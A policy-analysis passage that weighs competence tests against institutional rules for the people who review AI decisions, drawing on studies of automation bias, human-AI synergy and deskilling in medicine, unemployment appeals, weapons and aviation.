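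This evidence doesn't rule out that competence tests could help. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's mistaken scores, so people do sometimes catch errors. Most of the evidence also describes police officers, judges and experimental volunteers as researchers found them, so it doesn't show how well reviewers would do if they first had to pass a demanding test.

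Green's point about legitimacy is harder to answer with a competence test. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, when sentencing. The court worried about the tool's errors and biases, but approved its use because judges would have to exercise their own discretion. It upheld the sentence under appeal because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But the score is useful only if it sometimes changes a sentence, and in those cases the court's worries about errors and biases apply again.

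More skilled reviewers might strengthen this effect. Some critics consider police facial recognition unjust no matter how accurate it is, because it expands surveillance. If officers caught every false match, the police could defend the system more easily, but the critics' objection would still apply.

### What an agency would have to prove

Under Green's alternative, an agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing before using it. The agency would ask whether the use is acceptable at all, how much discretion the decision needs, and whether tests show the algorithm is accurate and fair. The algorithm could decide with little or no human involvement if the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy. People should decide alone if the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In other cases, people should also decide alone unless research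 shows the algorithm helps them.

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency would also need evidence that this improves decisions. Developers would first run quick, cheap laboratory experiments on members of the public, then repeat them with the staff who do the job. Nevada's unemployment agency would have to show that referees make better rulings with the drafting tool than without it.

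The agency would then publish its justification and seek approval from the public or an elected body. Since 2018, Cambridge, Massachusetts, has similarly required city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests a process like the one for new regulations, in which the agency must invite and respond to public comments.

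Public approval could determine whether a community wants a system, which no test of reviewers can do. It is less suited to technical questions. For example, a council that approved a tool in January would know little about how it fails after an update in June. Green's proposal is also about government, so it would not cover a private insurer or employer.

### How operators absorb the blame

One argument for institutional rules is that they are fairer to reviewers. Green describes how Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial-recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police department disciplined two of them, though senior officials had chosen to give officers the system. The police chief had admitted that it was wrong 96 percent of the time.

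*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people in this position to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The human operator is a "moral crumple zone" who protects the technology and the organisations behind it by taking the blame. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, operators shut off pumps that were helping to cool the reactor because they thought it contained too much water. News reports blamed human error, although the control room had no direct indicator of the water level and the reading the operators relied on was misleading.

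In 2009 an Air France jet crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and the pilots had raised the nose when they needed to lower it. The nose rose so far that the computer treated its readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. When a pilot lowered the nose, the warning came back, wrongly suggesting that he had made a mistake. According to Elish, American standards count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. No certificate covered how well the pilots and the automation worked together, so under these standards only the pilots could be judged to have failed. The official French report named several causes, including the blocked sensors, the system's feedback to the crew, and the crew's responses and training, but American news coverage focused on the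 pilots.

The crash also supports the case for practice. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbuses, and Elish notes that lost skill may have been one reason they failed to recover from the stall. Better sensors and alarms would have helped, and more manual flying might have helped too.

A mandatory test could make unfair blame more likely. Suppose a Nevada referee passes her test in March, the agency doubles her caseload in April, and she misses an error in a draft in June. The agency could point to her certificate and say that a competent person made the mistake. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes shifting liability away from the person in the loop, and *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that the law should account for failures that this person could not control. Without some protection of this kind, reviewers would have good reason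 to oppose a testing rule.

### Deciding what the human is for

Crootof and colleagues also want lawmakers to regulate the whole system, starting by deciding what role the human should play. Someone who corrects errors needs the power to change the result. Someone who explains decisions needs to understand them but doesn't need that power, and someone whose role is to absorb liability only needs to be present.

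American railway rules are an example of regulating the whole system. Companies that design automatic train-stopping systems have to consider how much information an operator can process, give adequate warning before the operator must act, and explain what the automation is doing. The rules also call for a record of assumptions about human performance, so that someone can later compare them with experience. Under a similar rule, the agency in Nevada might record that it expects referees to catch 80 of every 100 wrong drafts. It would then have to measure whether they do, so even a rule about the system would lead to some testing of people.

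Skill may also be useless if the organisation or the law discourages people from using it. Many US states require doctors to consult an algorithm before they prescribe opioids. A doctor who overrules a high risk score may face prosecution for overprescribing, so she may refuse the prescription even when she recognises that the algorithm has mistaken a cancer patient for a drug-seeker.

A poor enough system can also falsely accuse many people even when its reviewers help. Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud. An audit found that 93 percent of its accusations were wrong when no human took part, and 44 percent were wrong when a human reviewed them. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, but the reviewers probably helped. Even if better training had halved the number of false accusations after human review, 220 would have remained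 for every 1,000 reviewed accusations the agency actually made.

Crootof and colleagues suggest that regulators consider requiring reviewers to have expertise, training and the ability to spot anomalous results, alongside rules on design and working conditions.

### Certifying weapons before they are used

Missy Cummings makes a similar case about weapons in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019). In 1994, American fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. Humans controlled those weapons throughout, and one investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the deaths.

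Cummings argues that people cannot exercise meaningful control under that kind of time pressure, so the important decisions should come earlier. Senior officials would certify that a target is legitimate and set the conditions for attacking it. Manufacturers and the armed forces would have to prove that the weapon identifies targets and follows the rules of engagement better than a human would. Cummings would also end American manufacturers' legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

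This argument is good when an operator has very little time, as the Patriot crews did. But Cummings acknowledged in 2019 that nobody had worked out how to certify a weapon for changing and unfamiliar conditions, which enemies have good reason to create.

A certified system also depends on the competence of other people. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates and the review process had missed the mistake. Even if the bomb had been certified, it would have hit the same building. The analysts and officials who approved the target needed to detect the error, and a law could require them to prove their competence too.

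Certification may also be compatible with meaningful human control. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* quotes an early contributor to the debate who described it as "a set of processes and rules" rather than physical control of the weapon.

### What a test would have changed at Cigna

The insurance doctors who averaged 1.2 seconds on each denied claim worked for Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. In March 2023, ProPublica reported, based on internal records and interviews with former staff, that a computer program checked each claim against a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis and marked mismatches for denial. Doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, which one former Cigna doctor said takes "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

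Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022. At 1.2 seconds each, that is 100 hours of work. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, which is full-time work for more than 70 doctors over the two months.

Cigna had financial reasons to keep the process quick. It sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had cleared. In 2014 it estimated that adding one nerve test to the program's list would lead it to refuse 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save about $2.4 million. It expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them.

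If ProPublica's account is right, a test of medical competence would have changed very little, because doctors who passed it would have gone back to a process in which they saw no files.

One Cigna doctor who looked for errors says the company told her to work faster or risk losing her job. She had worked there for nearly 15 years, and she said the nurses who flagged cases for her were sending files with more and more mistakes. Her account appears in an article republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance.

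A test during ordinary work would have revealed more. If a regulator had planted 100 plainly wrong denials in the batches, doctors who never opened a file would have signed almost all of them. The regulator would have learned that the review did not work, but retraining or suspending the doctors would not have fixed it. To fix the review, the regulator would have needed the power to make Cigna change or abandon the process.

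Rules for institutions did not prevent the problem either. Many states already required a doctor to review medical denials, and California required insurers to investigate claims thoroughly and fairly. Cigna had used its system for more than a decade before ProPublica reported on it. The Hospitalist reported that two Cigna members later sued the company, alleging that it had broken California's rule. Planted errors could have given regulators evidence much sooner.

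### Fewer checks where the AI does better

If an AI system makes better decisions than its reviewer, having the reviewer check every case may do more harm than good. KMWorld's *Humans in Loops Flows and Dialogues* argues against involving a human who makes the system less accurate. It cites research in which AI detected fake hotel reviews more accurately alone than with human help.

We can see how this happens with the Nevada referee, who catches 80 percent of wrong drafts and wrongly rejects 5 percent of sound ones. Suppose every sound draft she rejects becomes a wrong ruling. The table compares her with a more skilled referee, who catches 90 percent of wrong drafts and rejects 0.5 percent of sound ones.

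| Referee | Wrong drafts per 1,000 | Wrong rulings after review |
|---|---|---|
| Original referee | 100 | 65 |
| Original referee | 10 | 52 |
| More skilled referee | 10 | 6 |

When the tool gets 100 drafts wrong, the original referee corrects 80 and spoils 45 that were right, so her review helps. When it gets only 10 wrong, she corrects 8 and spoils about 50, so claimants would be better off without her review. If *d* is the share of wrong drafts a referee catches and *f* is her false-alarm rate, her review reduces the number of wrong rulings only if the tool's error rate is above *f*/(*d* + *f*). This threshold is about 5.9 percent for the original referee and 0.6 percent for the more skilled one.

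In practice, a referee who rejects a sound draft may still write a correct ruling of her own and lose only time. But the calculation shows that an agency needs to know both the AI's error rate and how good its reviewers are before it can decide whether to drop the check.

Utah is trying a gradual reduction in physician review of AI prescriptions. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026) that Nolla Health's AI may now prescribe acne treatments from a short list of topical medicines without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, the physician reviews decisions after the AI has made them, and then checks a weekly sample.

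Acne creams would be a sensible place to start, since most mistakes should be minor and reversible. But 100 correct prescriptions in a row would be limited evidence, because an AI that was wrong 3 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of achieving that (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). An AI that was wrong 0.6 percent of the time would have the same chance of getting 500 right in a row. These figures assume that the physician notices every mistake. If the physician noticed only half, an AI that was wrong 6 percent of the time would be as likely to appear perfect over the first 100 patients as one that was wrong 3 percent of the time. The physician's competence therefore matters a great deal at the beginning, when the results could show whether it is safe to check less.

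Appeals are a weaker substitute for checking each case. If 10 percent of Cigna's 300,000 denials were wrong and 5 percent of the affected patients appealed, 28,500 wrong denials would stand even if every appeal succeeded. One patient, a doctor, appealed the denial of a $350 blood test, and an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Random audits can find errors that nobody appeals, but they correct only the sampled cases unless the organisation has to reopen the rest.

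### Testing people as part of the system

Audits need competent people too. Suppose an AI decides alone and an auditor rechecks 1,000 of its decisions, of which 100 are wrong. An auditor who approves everything will report an error rate of zero. One with the original referee's skill will report 12.5 percent, because she catches 80 of the errors and wrongly flags 45 correct decisions. If a test has already measured her detection and false-alarm rates, the agency can calculate the true error rate, which is (12.5 − 5)/(80 − 5) = 10 percent. If audits replace case-by-case review, fewer people need testing, but each auditor's competence matters more.

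Green's demand for evidence already includes a test of reviewers, since staff must show in experiments that they can oversee the algorithm. But these experiments assess staff as a group before the system is in use. A group of 20 referees might catch 75 percent of errors on average while two of them catch only 30 percent. A few years later, some of the 20 will have left and others may be out of practice. Green would have agencies monitor how staff use the algorithm, for example by tracking how often they override it, but a record of overrides does not show which errors the staff missed. Repeating the experiment at intervals and recording each person's results would bring Green's proposal close to step 5 of the ladder.

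Legislators could combine the two approaches by letting an organisation use an AI system only if its reviewers perform well enough under normal working conditions. The reviewers would face planted errors in their usual caseload, with their usual time and information. If they missed too many, the organisation would have to find out why. Reviewers who did well with more time or fuller files would need better working conditions, while those who still did badly would need training or a different job. Under this rule, Cigna would have had to change its process to keep using its system, and its doctors would not have taken the blame.

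This would not satisfy everyone who shares Green's concerns. Critics who think a system violates people's rights would still want the public to be able to reject it, however well its reviewers performed. Green also expects most human oversight to fail unless an agency proves otherwise. If that is right, many organisations would be unable to prove that their oversight works. They would have to abandon their systems or, where the AI was reliable enough, let it decide under audit, which would leave few reviewers to retest.

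## Do more skilled reviewers catch more AI errors?

Supporters of mandatory testing predict that more skilled reviewers will catch noticeably more of an AI system's errors. Supporters of a general duty also expect skill to help, but they think its effect depends so much on the task and the system that results from one job can't predict much about another. If Green is right that people mostly can't oversee algorithms reliably, even a demanding test would select reviewers who are only slightly better than the rest.

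Experiments on this question often mix three kinds of skill. Subject expertise is the ability to do the underlying work, such as reading a scan. Knowledge of AI is an understanding of how AI systems work and fail, which a course can teach. Practice in finding errors comes from looking for an AI system's mistakes and learning which ones you missed. A radiologist with 20 years' experience may have plenty of subject expertise but no practice in finding AI errors.

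### How often experts catch planted errors

The most direct recent measurement comes from *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that assesses videos of teaching. Researchers planted errors among the system's correct outputs and asked experts whether they agreed with each output. The experts caught 44 percent of the errors and wrongly disputed 10 percent of the correct outputs. They did better when the AI had reported something that wasn't there (51 percent) than when it had missed something (40 percent).

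That is poor for an overseer. Review at this standard would reduce errors only if the AI was wrong more than about 18.5 percent of the time (0.10 ÷ 0.54). The same calculation gave a threshold of 5.9 percent for the original Nevada referee.

Two studies measured how often wrong AI suggestions misled pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that automation bias in its purest form occurred about 7 percent of the time. It did not find that time pressure made this bias more frequent, but it recorded few cases and might have missed an effect. When pathologists did follow a wrong suggestion, time pressure seemed to make them shift further towards it.

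In the randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. Twelve of those 120, or one in ten, met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. The pathologists may not have caught all of the other 108, because they might have made some of the same mistakes without the AI.

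As supporters of a general duty would expect, these results vary too much to support a single pass mark for every job. They also don't show whether more expertise would have helped, which would require comparing more and less experienced reviewers.

### Experience and wrong suggestions

Two small experiments in radiology compared how well more and less skilled reviewers catch AI errors. In the more recent one, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. On some scans the AI marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, where there was none.

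In the older and better-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues told 27 radiologists that an AI system would suggest a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast-imaging findings, for each of 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Mammograms rated correctly when it was wrong | Scans with a false AI finding: rated unremarkable without AI | The same scans: rated unremarkable with AI |
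|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups of radiologists read the mammograms almost equally accurately. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. An employer who looked only at overall accuracy while the AI was working well would hardly have noticed this difference.

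The aneurysm results pose more of a problem for test design. Without AI, the inexperienced and the most experienced radiologists rated the same share of these scans as unremarkable. With AI, the false findings strongly swayed the inexperienced radiologists but did not change how often the most experienced group rated scans as unremarkable. A test of unaided reading on these scans would have given the two groups the same score and failed to show that the inexperienced group was more easily misled by AI.

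Both experiments are too small to show how large the effect is. Each percentage in the aneurysm study comes from 30 readings. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) shows that the mammogram study had only five very experienced radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the mammogram "AI" was simulated, so the study measured reactions to supposed AI advice rather than to a working product. The suggestions were also wrong in 30 percent of the later cases, far more often than in the lung pathology trial. Because the radiologists always saw a suggestion, some of the gap between the groups may reflect how hard the 12 mammograms were for beginners.

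In another older experiment, 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on 200 MRI scans, once with AI and once without, two weeks apart. Nine were sports-medicine experts, 16 were trainees in that field and 15 were other orthopaedic doctors. AI raised the experts' accuracy from 96.5 to 98.2 percent. It raised the other orthopaedic doctors' accuracy from 79.0 to 95.5 percent, close to what the experts achieved without AI.

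The clinicians made 290 errors in 8,000 diagnoses with the AI. The researchers attributed 132 of those errors, or 45.5 percent, to automation bias, because the clinician had been right without the AI and then adopted its wrong answer. The AI also corrected 833 of the clinicians' mistakes. On the scans the AI got wrong, the study's counts show that the clinicians' accuracy fell from about 77 percent by themselves to 67 percent when they could see its answer.

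Automation bias affected clinicians at every level of expertise, and every clinician the researchers interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them. So a deployer can't find out by asking its reviewers whether they defer too much to the AI.

### Experts who distrust a correct AI

Expertise might also make reviewers reject more good advice. Medical Economics reported in August 2026 that roughly three quarters of studies on "algorithm aversion" find that people distrust and override algorithmic advice, even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. The effect is strongest among highly trained experts, including doctors.

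In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), doctors who reviewed a reasoning model's output trusted a wrong answer in 67 cases and distrusted a right one in 37. They made significantly fewer of these mistakes overall with an "agentic" model, which used tools whose results they could check. Because the choice of system affected how well doctors judged its output, this finding supports the case for regulating systems as well as people.

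### What training about AI has achieved

Laws most often require training about AI, which is quicker to provide than decades of experience. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, tested how 44 doctors in Pakistan handled bad AI advice after completing a 20-hour course on what chatbots can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

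Each doctor diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the doctors who received error-free recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the entire loss came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points.

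Only about 70 percent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some doctors in the flawed-advice group probably never saw the errors. The effect on those who did may have been larger than the measured effect.

The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not protect these doctors from bad advice. It can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken the course. Doctors without the course might have lost the same 14 points, or more. For lawmakers, the result is mainly a warning about relying on recorded training, step 3 of the ladder, because all 44 doctors could have shown an inspector proof of a fairly substantial course.

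The knee-scan clinicians had a shorter briefing. The researchers told them how accurate the AI was, explained its confidence levels, showed them examples of right and wrong diagnoses, and warned them not to rely on it completely. Their scores still fell ten points when the AI was wrong.

Evidence from laboratory experiments that predate current AI systems suggests that practice works better than warnings. People who had experienced automation failures during training checked the automation more carefully afterwards. The "forced error" mode that Spain's AI supervisor recommends would give reviewers this kind of experience with the system they use.

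But even careful reviewers can miss errors. A referee who has learned to look up every citation in a draft ruling will find a statute that doesn't exist, but she needs legal expertise to see that a real one doesn't apply. None of the recent experiments described here compared reviewers who had practised on an AI's errors with those who had not, so we don't know how much this practice helps.

### Recognising a problem and acting on it

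A reviewer may judge a case correctly and still follow the AI when deciding what to do. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, published in October 2026, describes an experiment in which trainee radiologists read breast images alongside a language model's risk estimates, some of which were wrong. The trainees assigned each case a BI-RADS category and then recommended next steps for the patient. When the estimate was wrong but they had chosen the right category, they still changed their recommendation to follow the AI 19.4 percent of the time. They chose the wrong category but made the right recommendation in only 4.3 percent of evaluations.

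A test that asked these trainees only to classify images would have overestimated how well they protected patients. Similarly, a test for Nevada's referees could ask them to mark the errors in a draft, but it would also need to record whether they changed the ruling.

The effort of correcting errors can also stop people from doing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, and when they viewed AI more favourably. An agency could reduce the extra work without training anyone, by making a draft as easy to reject as to approve.

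Sometimes reviewers have good reasons of their own not to intervene. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied this in a 2023 experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. One group had no AI, another had recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the third had recommendations from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans.

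The professionals followed the discriminatory "generic" AI as readily as the fair one, even though the researchers had told them that the generic AI took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They tended to favour women without AI, lost that preference with the fair AI, and favoured men with the generic AI. In its account of the study, the EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

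Even when the AI strongly favoured one applicant, these professionals chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe their behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The professionals overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences.

The experiment does not compare more and less skilled reviewers, so it can't show whether better reviewers would have prevented more discrimination. It also gave participants little reason to prevent it. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants performed, and most would have earned more by following either AI every time. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of what was fair. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. An employer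 could provide both, and the feedback would give reviewers practice in finding errors. But if the employer rewarded recruiters only for how well their hires performed, even skilled recruiters might leave a discriminatory ranking unchanged.

### When the AI is better than the reviewer

A reviewer's false alarms can outweigh the errors they catch. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish error detection from the more demanding goal of "synergy", in which a human and an AI together do better than either alone.

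The largest analysis of synergy is *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53, a medium-sized effect. But in the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, people working with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. Leaving out unusual experiments reduced this shortfall to 0.20.

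An earlier analysis by the same researchers, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. When the human was better alone, the combination outperformed the human by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better alone, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. In more than 95 percent of the systems, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does.

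One of the experiments shows the pattern clearly because it used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people were right 81 percent and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This hypothesis would explain why subject expertise helped the radiologists most when the AI was wrong.

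Doctors' results with chatbots are consistent with the average. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 50 doctors in which access to a chatbot did not significantly improve their diagnoses. The chatbot alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who used conventional resources. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a newer trial in which doctors consulted the AI for either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements improved on conventional resources, but neither proved better than the AI alone.

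Despite these averages, a reviewer who is less accurate than the AI can still be useful. In the knee-scan experiment, the AI was right on 90.9 percent of readings and the clinicians alone on 87.2 percent, but together they reached 96.4 percent. The clinicians corrected about two thirds of the AI's errors and were wrong on fewer than 1 percent of the scans it had read correctly. Review that good would correct more errors than it introduced as long as the AI's error rate was above about 1 percent. The AI and the clinicians often failed on different scans, and seeing the AI's confidence may have helped the clinicians decide when to disagree with it.

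Dividing the work may also help. In the 2026 analysis, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, though the analysis can't show that the division caused the improvement. This approach could plausibly help the Nevada referee. She could assess the witnesses' credibility from the hearing record herself and use the tool to find the relevant statutes, instead of reviewing a complete ruling.

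Because these results depend on how the human compares with the AI, a reviewer's value can change while her skill stays the same. Suppose a reviewer is more accurate than the tool when she passes her test, and the supplier then releases a much better version. By the next test, she may be less accurate than the tool, and her changes may spoil more drafts than they fix. An agency would need to repeat the comparison after a major update, even if it wasn't worried that its reviewers' skills were fading.

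A professional title doesn't reliably predict how this comparison will turn out. In the 2024 analysis, synergy did not differ significantly by type of participant, while in the 2026 analysis, people recruited from online work platforms gained less from AI than others did. How well each person performed without the AI, relative to the AI alone, was a much stronger predictor.

### How the three predictions fare

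The strongest evidence is for subject expertise, though most of it comes from radiology. If Nevada's referees resembled the radiologists in the mammogram experiment, inexperienced referees would let through about 80 of every 100 wrong drafts, and very experienced ones about 55. That difference is larger than we would expect from Green's argument. But about 55 claimants would still get wrong decisions, so he is right to doubt that an agency can make an unreliable tool safe by hiring better reviewers.

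The case for a compulsory course on AI is much weaker. No study here measures how much such a course adds, and the doctors in Pakistan were still vulnerable to AI errors after a 20-hour course. Practice at spotting a system's own errors is more promising. An agency could test it cheaply by giving the practice to half of its reviewers first, then planting errors in everyone's caseload and comparing how many each group catches.

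## Do reviewers lose skill when AI does the routine work?

A referee who passes a demanding test before she starts using Nevada's appeals tool may find far fewer errors three years later, or she may do just as well. If reviewers generally keep their skill, one test at the start would be enough, with another whenever the AI system changes substantially. If they lose it, an old pass is poor evidence of how well they review now, so the law would need to require periodic retesting.

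### The colonoscopy study in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the large bowel that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspected growths on the screen as the doctor works. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined whether doctors who regularly used such a tool found fewer adenomas when it was off.

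Four Polish centres introduced the tool at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had AI. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the change with 648 from the three months after it, all done without AI. They left out the first 100 at each centre after the change, to allow for the doctors getting used to the tool. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average. The patients' median age was 61, and 59 percent were women.

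Before the change, the doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4 percent of patients. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4 percent among patients they examined without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points. Given the study's size, the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

The rate fell at all four centres, but by 12 points at one and by less than one point at another. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls. Part of that pattern could be due to chance, if those centres had an unusually good three months before the change. The doctors found advanced adenomas about as often as before, so they may mainly have missed less dangerous growths, although the numbers are too small to be sure.

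### Lost skill, less effort or different patients

Nobody knows how many of these patients had an adenoma, so a lower rate could mean that the doctors missed more adenomas or that fewer patients had one.

The patients may well have differed. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. Budzyń and colleagues could adjust for age and sex but did not know why 37 percent of the patients had been referred.

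The doctors may also have been busier. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. These figures may exaggerate the extra work, because they cover only diagnostic examinations and the doctors had stopped doing screening ones. The researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they were hurrying.

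Osmani also doubted that doctors with so much experience could lose a skill in three months. The study's numbers support this doubt, because the doctors kept practising without the tool. After it arrived, they still did almost half of their colonoscopies without it, and the number they did without it fell by less than a fifth.

If AI caused the fall, it more likely changed how the doctors worked than reduced their skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to an aid become less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI. Such a change in how doctors work would harm patients as much as a loss of skill, but a formal retest might not detect it. A doctor who can still find adenomas when she tries hard could pass an exam every year and go on missing them at work. Planting errors in ordinary work without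 warning would detect this problem better.

### Newer studies of colonoscopy

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across, so the Norwegian rates in the table cannot be compared directly with the Polish ones.

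| Doctors | Without AI, before using it | With AI | Without AI, after starting to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after giving up the tool than before using it, but the study was too small to rule out a substantial loss. The results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors' final phase came on average about 17 months after their first, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss.

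The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it entirely. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors each did between 47 and 260 colonoscopies in the last phase, which may have been enough practice to recover. A reviewer whose tool suddenly fails is more like the Polish doctors, because she was probably using it the day before.

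A Japanese study is more reassuring. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied a centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Over three years, the doctors' adenoma detection rate without AI did not decline, and the doctors who had been best at finding them improved. The analysis covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

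This study was not randomised either. The doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8 percent of the patients they examined without AI and 0.7 percent of those they examined with it. In their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the researchers said the gap probably reflected unmeasured differences between the patients. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) welcomed the findings but noted that the team included developers of the AI system.

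*Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Budzyń and two colleagues have themselves called that study "hypothesis-generating". The study gives regulators a reason to monitor unaided performance but does not establish that doctors lost ability because they practised less. The Polish and Japanese doctors kept doing much of their work without AI. A referee who receives an AI draft for every appeal would get far less practice, so these studies may understate her risk of losing skill.

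### What pilots forget

Airline pilots have relied on automation for decades. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation switched off. Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, reports that the pilots still scanned their instruments and controlled the aircraft well, even though they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with cognitive tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that this was "flat-out intellectual work", because pilots have to build and keep updating a picture of where they are.

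Two other studies link manual flying performance to recent practice. Gan and Gan report that Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) found this link in simulator tests of airline pilots. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precise landing approach by hand. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school did.

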